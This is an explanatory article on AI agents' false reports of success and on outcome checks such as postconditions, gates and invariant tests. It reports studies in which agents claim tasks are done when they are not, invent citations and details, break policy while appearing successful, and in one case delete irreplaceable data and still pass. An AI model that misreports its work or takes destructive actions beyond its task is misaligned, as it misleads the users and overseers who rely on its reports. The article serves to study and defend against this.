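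The most noticeable mistakes are often consequences of earlier ones. The researchers had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes into new errors and knock-on effects. Mistakes in how the agent acted, such as rejected commands and pointless repetition, were the most common group, but only 35% of them were new errors, compared with 69% of mistakes in reasoning. New errors fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Fixing the command that failed will therefore often leave the cause in place.

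Language models were not good at finding the cause either. The researchers gave failed runs to six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for the first mistake. The best scores were 26.8% on coding runs, 32.3% on command-line runs and 63.2% on scientific tasks, which averaged only ten steps. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of coding runs, which would save a human reviewer a lot of reading. All six models are older than the current ones. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job did better than the larger ones they compared it with.

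In about 43% of the failed runs, the problem built up over several weak decisions and had no clear turning point. Even when there was one, the two readers sometimes disagreed about where it was, and a third reader had to decide.

Whether an agent recovered from its first mistake depended heavily on the feedback it received. Coding agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of cases, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the tests and error messages that programming tools provide. Agents at the command line usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback on whether a repair had worked. The researchers treat these comparisons as tentative because they rest on smaller samples. If the pattern holds, the *d* in the formula depends at least as much on the agent's surroundings as on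 the agent, and a figure measured on coding tasks will be too optimistic for work without tests.

A run can also do hidden damage and still produce the right result. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent still built the project, and the run passed. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A simple text search missed 77% of these actions, and a test of the finished project would not have checked for them.

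## Why reviewers and tests miss false success

Before accepting an agent's work, a company may run tests, ask an employee to review it, or have another language model read the transcript. Each of these checks catches some false reports. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's account cannot confirm that the work is finished, and neither can a test that passes either way. The indicator lamp at Three Mile Island had the same limitation, because it showed only that a relief valve had been sent the signal to close, not that the valve had closed.

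### How LLM judges read a transcript

An LLM judge is a language model that decides from a transcript whether an agent completed its task. Advani tested five of them, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 300 customer-service runs from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

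Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5.

No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, including prompts that supplied a checklist or told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani deleted the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. When Advani gave three judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, so the specification helped it no more than deleting the closing message did.

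Advani argues that judges miss false success because they take confident language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave failure scores that averaged 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used phrases such as "successfully" than when it admitted failure. Giving weight to an admission is sensible, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But the judges could barely tell false claims of success from true ones, so an agent that had failed got a lower failure score by hiding it. Developers who used such a judge to grade agents during training would be rewarding false claims of success.

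Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, where the judges had only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. They seemed to treat long, complex lists as evidence of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.37, which fell to 0.27 when Advani added the task and a reminder that calls that only read data can't change anything. However, this test compared false successes with admitted failures. The agent had failed in both, so a perfect judge would give every run the same high failure score and have an AUROC of 0.5. The AppWorld results therefore support Advani's account of what sways judges, but they don't measure how well judges separate false successes from real ones.

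A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. Advani trained a text classifier on labelled runs to detect false success from counts of words and word pairs. On tasks that were not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.83. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

Suppose a company has people review 10% of its runs. According to Advani, the reviewers would see 72% of the false successes if the classifier picked the runs, but only 13% if the best judge picked them. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. In 10,000 runs with 700 false successes, reviewers working with the classifier would check 1,000 runs, find about 500 false successes and miss the other 200.

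The gap between the classifier's 72% and the judge's 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage, because the two samples contain different shares of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes found. It is about 7% in the classifier's sample (10% × 50% / 72%) and about 45% in the judge's (10% × 58% / 13%). In the judge's sample, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so it gives the fairer comparison, and the classifier is still clearly better, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

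The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the business it was trained on. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, it had an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.70, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised this to about 0.8. Because the classifier learns wording, an agent can also fool it by phrasing things differently. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped, for both classifiers and judges.

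### What a judge has to be shown

Newer models may do better than Advani's judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, but no model can find a fault that leaves no trace in what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated support desk. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check.

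Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text was identical, so these rates don't show that it could detect the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It did worse when it was given every step but told to judge only the reply.

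Even the judge that checked every step rarely compared the reply with the evidence. In some runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Mohammadi also replaced the scripted agent with a language model. In a rerun with the same instructions, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that a rule-based checker had found faulty. In the other seven, the agent had stopped early and written a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved. This agrees with Advani's results. The judge was a small model, with 14 billion parameters, so a larger one might check replies more carefully.

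Judges do better when they can see evidence that the agent did not write. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs of agents operating phone apps, 47% of which people had labelled as failures. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots from each run, agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. With only the final screenshot, agreement fell to 85.5%. The labellers worked from the same screens, so they too could have missed a change that never appeared there. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that use desktop software, a judge agreed with human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that read the application's state agreed on 113.

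### Tests that a wrong fix can pass

Software tests read the result itself, so confident language can't sway them. They can only check what their author thought of, though.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) and passes if the patch satisfies the project's tests. The developers who originally fixed the problem usually wrote those tests to check their own fix.

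Django, a tool for building websites, passes a password to a database program that accepts only text. The developers fixed a problem with this step by converting the password to text first, but their test used the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 AI-written patches that left out the conversion and still passed. A numeric password would have made them fail. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django problem in which the tests checked the function that the fix changed, but not a second function that the change affected.

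To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a language model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests that rejected them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Because a new test can be too strict, the researchers also checked theirs against correct patches written in other ways and loosened any test that rejected one.

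Earlier audits found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong, and *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Verified. The audits covered different agents, but the difference probably also reflects how thoroughly each team checked. UTBoost strengthened the tests for 10 of the 500 problems, while Yu and colleagues strengthened them for about half.

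A patch can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that about half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

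Only some of these rejections are cases of false success. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for being poorly written. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Failing the tests was much better evidence that a patch was bad than passing them was that it was good. METR had the maintainers review some failed patches for 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one. This does not hold for every benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task had never mentioned, so they failed correct work. Others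 checked too little, which was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review and in 9.4% according to experienced engineers. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

Even a test that reads the final state perfectly doesn't show how the agent got there. If an agent refunds an eligible customer without checking eligibility, the database will be correct, but the same agent would also refund an ineligible customer.

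Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such cases corrupt success. They tested three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and counted a success only if the agent also followed company policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Tasks | Success by final state | Success that met all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
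|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking by final state but lower once the six conditions applied. Its failures included wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. GPT-5 more often broke a rule, or promised an action and never carried it out. All violations count equally under the conditions, so a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. The 78% is therefore not the share of successes that did serious harm. All three models date from 2025.

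An LLM judge sorted the runs here, with access to the company's policy, the correct solution and the whole transcript. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% of them. Its corrupt labels were therefore usually right, but this check didn't measure how many violations it missed. The judge also had an easier job than Advani's judges, since it could compare what the agent said and did with a written rule.

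An agent can also give a correct answer without doing the work it was meant to do. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chipmaker Infineon that uses agents to look up values in component datasheets. During development, one model gave the right value for every question without ever opening a datasheet, and made up the passages it cited. A setting that forced its answers into a fixed format had blocked it from calling any tools. The accuracy check passed every answer, and the fault was found only when someone read the log of tool calls. Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that flag a correct answer if the agent skipped the tools for reading or cross-checking the document. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound answers, but they can't catch an agent that opens the datasheet and misreads it.

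### What people overlook

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who made judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

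Programmers checking code are closer to the first group. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, 79% rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

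The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not have revealed this, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants had evidence like this on the screen and did not realise what it meant.

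### Why rare false reports are harder to catch

False reports become harder for reviewers to catch as they become rarer, even if the reviewers' judgement stays the same. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of false reports and 5% of true ones. If 2,000 of 10,000 reports are false, the reviewer suspects 1,600 false reports and 400 true ones, so 80% of the suspicions are right. If only 50 are false, the reviewer suspects 40 false reports and about 500 true ones, so only 7% of the suspicions are right. A reviewer whose suspicions are usually wrong will probably stop acting on them, as the Therac-25 operator stopped acting on low-dose messages.

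The same arithmetic applies to LLM judges. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

Checking is also less worthwhile when false reports are rare. If each check takes five minutes and one report in 200 is false, a reviewer who never misses spends nearly 17 hours for each false report found. Skipping the check is reasonable when a missed mistake would do less harm than losing that much time. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

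In the programming experiment, a single success may have made participants less careful. When a hidden defect immediately followed a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, participants fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, when their oversight matters most.

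A more reliable agent can still leave fewer errors undetected. In the example above, the reviewer misses 400 false reports when one in five is false. When one in 200 is false, a reviewer who has stopped checking altogether misses only 50. But users will believe those 50 more readily, and may trust the agent with more important work.

### When people do catch them

In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but they were better at recognising defects. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

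What reviewers see can also affect whether they notice errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the second, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. Each display came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

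The researchers then built a full interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A clearer summary of an agent's work can therefore make a false report more convincing unless it also directs the reviewer to the evidence. In the first study, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two.

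## Ways to check the outcome itself

The participant who trusted the agent's log could have noticed the missing item by opening the cart. A program can make the same kind of check after every action if someone has specified what it should find.

### A condition and a second reading

Suppose an agent has to refund $686 for order 10482. A developer can write the postcondition like this:

- Exactly one refund exists for the payment on order 10482.
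- Its amount is $686.
- Its status is "succeeded".
- No other order has a new refund from this task.

After the agent sends the command, the harness fetches the payment records again and tests each line. A check that looked only for a refund would also pass if the agent had refunded $68.60 or had refunded the full amount twice. The last line fails if the agent refunded the wrong customer before the right one.

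The check must be able to return true, false or unknown. When a refund seems to be missing, the harness may only have read stale data. If the check could return only true or false, a wrong "false" might lead the harness to pay the customer twice, and a wrong "true" might lead it to send the customer a false message. With "unknown", the harness can wait and read again. The verifier that Mansoor and colleagues built returns these three values and never changes anything, so repeating it is harmless.

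*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a harness that requires an agent to read a record again after changing it. The harness keeps a ledger of facts from tool responses but leaves out responses to commands that change something. After a refund, the ledger shows the old state until the agent rereads the record.

In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), such checks reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. In the 27 pairs where only part of the effect had occurred and the response overstated it, the reduction was 52 points. The checks did not help one GPT model, because it already reported cautiously.

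An extra read takes little effort, but writing the conditions takes more because a program cannot derive them from the command. For example, it cannot determine from "refund $686" that a second refund would be wrong.

### Checking before a retry

A timeout leaves the agent unsure whether to try again. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft web standard, Jena and Dalal (2025) call an operation idempotent if repeating it gives the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but sending a message is not. When a client sends a message, it can attach an idempotency key, which lets the server recognise a repeat and return the earlier result.

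According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the company's API saves the first response for each idempotency key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a server error. Version 2 tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated response. In version 1, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and the same request then counts as a new one. Jena and Dalal warn that a client cannot assume an unfamiliar server will honour a key.

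Mansoor and colleagues combined keys with postconditions in one procedure:

1. Send the action with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a definite success or a definite failure, accept it.
3. If the response is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait and test the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition is true, report success. If it is unknown, wait and test again. If it is false, send the action again with the same key.
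5. When the attempts run out, report failure.

The tests used a simulator and an agent running on Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, 35% of actions timed out after the server had received them, and reads, partial writes and conflicts caused further problems. The comparison agent retried without checking.

| Task | Faults | Success: blind retry | Success: check first | Repeated effects: blind retry | Repeated effects: check first |
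|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The drop in repeated effects was statistically significant in four of the six rows and nearly significant in the first two. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

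In a separate run, the researchers tested an agent that checked the outcome after an ambiguous response but never retried. It completed about 80% of its tasks, compared with 72% for the full procedure and 58% for blind retries. The check therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, while each retry adds another chance for something to go wrong.

The procedure can still produce false reports. Step 2 accepts a definite success without reading the state, so a server that returns 200 after doing half the work will pass. Step 5 can report a false failure because it treats "unknown" as "false". Testing the postcondition after every change and reporting "unknown" to the user would fix both problems. The success test was also too lenient. At the highest fault level, a fifth of the "check first" runs repeated an effect, yet every customer activation counted as a success.

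How the harness makes the key also matters. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If the model rewords a message before retrying, or the retry falls into the next window, the key changes and the server treats the retry as a new action. Storing one key for each intended action avoids this.

### Measurements before a claim

Mechanical design is a good field for testing claims that a task is complete, because software can measure the finished object exactly. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) tested agents on written specifications for 13 parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. The agents wrote code to build each part as a solid in a design program, and the study then checked the parts against 122 requirements, including dimensions, hole positions and volume.

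In the simplest condition, the agent wrote its code once and could add the word "DONE" to claim that the part met the specification. In the "measure, then claim" condition, the harness ran the code and returned the part's measurements, but not the target values or whether the part had passed. If the agent wrote "DONE" alongside new code, the harness rejected the claim and returned the resulting part's measurements. The agent could then repeat the claim or correct the part.

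Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) tried every part three times, for 156 attempts per condition. An attempt counted as a silent failure if the agent claimed to be done and the code produced a valid solid that failed at least one requirement.

| | One attempt, no measurements | Measurements, old rule on claims | Measure, then claim | Separate checker |
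|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Claims that were correct | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 14 (9.0%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |

Without measurements, the agents claimed success 153 times and were wrong 55 times. In 33 of those cases the code produced no valid part, which an engineer would notice at once, and the other 22 were silent failures.

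The second column of results comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to find out what it contributes. The agents received the same measurements as in the third column, but the harness accepted "DONE" next to code that it had not yet measured. The share of correct claims was hardly better than with no measurements. Agents could finish before the measurements of their last version arrived, and many evidently did. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement in the third column to the rule on claims, although the rule could not be enforced without the measurements.

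The evidence for the rule is stronger for correct claims than for silent failures. The difference in silent failures, 14 to 5, could be chance (p = 0.056), and Qwen had none under the old rule and two under the new one. The researchers also ran two of the models under the old rule three months later than under the new one.

In the last column, one model acted as planner, coder and checker. The checker received the measurements and decided whether the part was finished. This setup's claims were about as reliable, but it made far fewer of them, 89 compared with 126. It held back 11 correct parts. In 53 attempts the coder never produced a valid solid, and the researchers think this was because it received the checker's comments instead of the raw error messages. A second agent therefore added nothing here beyond what the rule had achieved.

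Measuring first took about 13 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads) as a single attempt, and twice as many output tokens. Measuring also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on the results. DeepSeek's model built a bushing whose bore stopped halfway through, noted this in its final reply, and still wrote "DONE".

### Counts that have to add up

Some answers have no separate record to compare them with. If an agent asks a database how many customers in Ohio have paid, the database's reply is the only evidence. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, check such replies by asking related questions. For any two conditions A and B, a correct database must satisfy

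N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose Ohio has 120 customers, of whom 70 have paid. The three counts should be 70, 50 and 120. If the database ignores the condition on payment, it returns 120 for all three, and 120 + 120 is not 120.

Their system, SilentGuard, runs this test in the harness. When a count fails twice, the harness removes the number from the response. It then accepts only a count that has passed the test. After rejecting two other answers, it replies that the count cannot be determined. The table shows the averages for seven open models when the database silently misread their requests.

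| What the harness did | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Added a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Added a warning and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The warning alone had little effect on the models' answers. With an earlier version, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but they still gave the suspect number in 64% of runs. Some newer models respond better. A warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, though it hardly helped two other GPT-5.6 models.

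SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. This helps when a wrong number would do more harm than a missing one. On a database without faults, the models were correct 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard.

The identity can't detect an error if the counts still add up. Suppose the database also counts 20 customers marked "paid late" as "paid". It returns 90, 30 and 120, which add up, but the right answer is 70, not 90. Dip and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of fault that they wrote after finishing it, and the share of wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. They also tried a version that recalculated a failed count in a different way. It returned more correct counts on the same faults, but 49 of its repairs were wrong and still labelled "verified", so the unchecked repairs created new false success signals.

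These faults are common in real services. Of 15 public research databases, 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. When agents had documentation with one wrong filter name, 89.8% of their answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced that to 21.3%. Almost all of that gain came from a much simpler check, which rejects any parameter missing from the service's published list. That check can't detect a wrong value in a valid parameter, such as a date in the wrong format.

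SilentGuard roughly doubled the run time on a faulty database, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, but made no extra model calls. The researchers list reading back a change as a possible check, but tested only requests for information.

### Warnings that name another tool

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) had more success with warnings. Their program records properties that held in every clean run of a tool, for example that prices are positive or that the order number in the response matches the one in the request. When a later response breaks one of these rules, the harness leaves the response in place and adds a notice with the broken rule and a list of other tools that could do the same step.

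On ToolMaze, a set of multi-step tasks with planted faults, four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notices and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them. The gain came from the list of tools in the notices. In a follow-up, notices without the list did no better than no notices, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. This probably explains why the warnings in the SilentGuard tests failed. The faulty database gave the same wrong answer every time, and the agents had no better source to consult.

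The notices added 7% to the cost of a run. A reviewer model that checked every call before it ran added 498% and helped less, although the researchers had to rebuild that reviewer from its published description.

A learned rule can catch only the kinds of error it can express. To test this, one person wrote faults based on real incidents without knowing which rules the program could learn. The monitor detected about 46% of them. On one model's runs, it found 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. On runs without faults, false alarms did not change the overall completion rate, but five tasks that had succeeded without notices failed with them, and five that had failed without notices succeeded with them.

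### Rules checked before an action

A gate checks a proposed action before it happens. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four gates for the simulated airline in tau2-bench. The airline's tool cancels any existing booking, even if policy forbids the cancellation. In 78% of a GPT-4o mini agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had returned an error.

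Before a cancellation, the gate reads the booking and checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the harness blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with three times as many runs produced nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

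The gate checks the booking itself, so a customer can't get around it by persuading the agent. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

Gates need checking too. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which should have gone through. If a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call proceed, so the call's result alone doesn't show whether the gate approved it or crashed.

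A gate also doesn't check whether the right action followed. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. The method works only for rules that a program can check using stored data. The gates did not improve results in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforced most of the rules. They use no extra model calls, so the main burden is writing and auditing them.

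### Repeated comparison with the desired state

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of computers, checks the state repeatedly, whereas a read-back checks it only once. A user records a desired state, such as three running copies of a web server. A small program called a controller counts the copies, starts another if it finds only two, and keeps repeating this check. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which is an example of a closed loop in control engineering.

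This approach needs no special procedure for a lost command, because the next count still shows two copies. It also repairs later damage, such as a server crashing overnight. According to the documentation, a busy system may never reach a stable state, and this is acceptable as long as the controllers keep making useful changes.

The shop with 485 unconfirmed refunds could work in a similar way. It would keep a list of refunds that customers should have received and compare it every night with the banks' confirmations. A refund would leave the list only when the money had arrived, so one that bounced would stay visible.

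Correcting payments automatically, as a controller corrects the number of running servers, would be dangerous. A controller that reads an old count may start an extra web server, but it can stop that server later. If a payment program overlooks yesterday's refund, it may send a second one, and the shop may never get that money back. The program therefore needs a "pending" state and an idempotency key, or it should only alert a person.

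Reconciliation also requires a continuous stream of reads, and it protects only what the user has written into the desired state. For example, Kubernetes marks a job "finished" once its programs exit normally, even if one of them wrote the wrong figures into a file.

### Checks that share a fault with the action

All these methods depend on what the check reads. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't prevent failures when the verifier reads an outdated or incomplete state.

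Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions fail, and in 50 of those cases the same fault also corrupts the record used to check the outcome. A perfect check of that record will miss those 50 failures. A check that detects only 90% of failures but uses an unaffected source will miss 20. Finding a second source can therefore help more than improving the check, which is why railways use evidence from contacts on the rails and American regulators asked for a detector at the relief valve or its discharge pipe.

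A condition can also leave something out, as Rodrigues and colleagues found in their own tests. One agent had designed a plate 8 mm thick with holes only 5 mm deep, and the first tests accepted it because they measured the width of the holes but not the depth. When the researchers applied stricter tests to 519 stored attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass.

### Effects that arrive late or cannot be undone

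An agent usually stops within minutes, but a refund can take weeks to arrive. If the harness checks the bank account straight away, it should record the result as "unknown", and someone has to check again later.

How long to wait depends on how quickly successful refunds arrive. Suppose 98% of refunds succeed, and 90% of those arrive within five days and 99% within fifteen. Among 1,000 refunds, 118 will still be missing after five days. Only 20 of these have failed, so the chance that a missing refund has failed is about 17%. After fifteen days, about 30 are missing and the chance is 67%. A useful message would include a date: "If the money is not there by the 20th, contact us." Whoever handles the complaint should look up the original refund before sending another, because the idempotency key may have expired by then.

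For an irreversible action, a read-back comes too late. It can confirm that an agent emailed a salary list to the wrong person, but it can't recall the email. Preventing the harm requires a check before the action, such as a gate, a preview for the user or a delay during which the user can cancel. Most of the results above come from simulators, where mistakes have no real consequences. Panthi and Abdelfattah state that their experiments do not establish safety for irreversible actions.

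### Outcomes that no program can read

An agent that manages a patient's prescriptions can use pharmacy records to confirm that the patient collected the tablets. A pill box with a sensor can record when somebody opened it. Neither shows that the patient swallowed a tablet. A blood test could show this for some drugs, but few patients would accept one every day.

The agent can still report accurately if it states only what it has confirmed and asks the patient about the rest: "You collected the tablets on Monday. Have you taken today's?" The patient may forget or answer falsely, but has seen what the agent's tools cannot check. People who can see the result may also expose a false report quickly, as customers in the telecom tasks could.

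The same limit applies to the mechanical parts. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that a part can pass every test and still be impossible to manufacture or unfit for its purpose.

### A bracket with two possible depths

One of the 13 design tasks was to design an L-shaped bracket with a base of 60 × 40 mm and an upright wall 8 mm thick. The specification did not make clear whether the 40 mm included the wall, so the bracket's overall depth could be either 40 mm or 48 mm.

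The researchers' tests required 40 mm, which follows the usual practice for angle brackets. But a mechanical engineer on the team, who graded a sample of parts without seeing the test results, read the specification the other way. The bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the three main conditions, and he accepted 9 of those 13.

Excluding the bracket task, silent failures fell from 11.1% of attempts with no measurements to 1.4% with "measure, then claim", so the method's benefit does not depend on that task. But three of the five silent failures that remained under that method involved the bracket. Exact measurement can't settle these cases, because an agent that intended 48 mm, measured 48 mm and reported that it was done had correctly checked its work against its own reading of the request.

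Asking the user "Does the 40 mm include the wall?" would have resolved the ambiguity, but an agent that has noticed only one reading has no reason to ask. A harness could have two agents write the postconditions separately before either starts work, then ask the user about any difference, such as 40 mm in one and 48 mm in the other. If both agents chose the same wrong reading, the harness wouldn't ask, and the user wouldn't discover the mistake until the bracket arrived.
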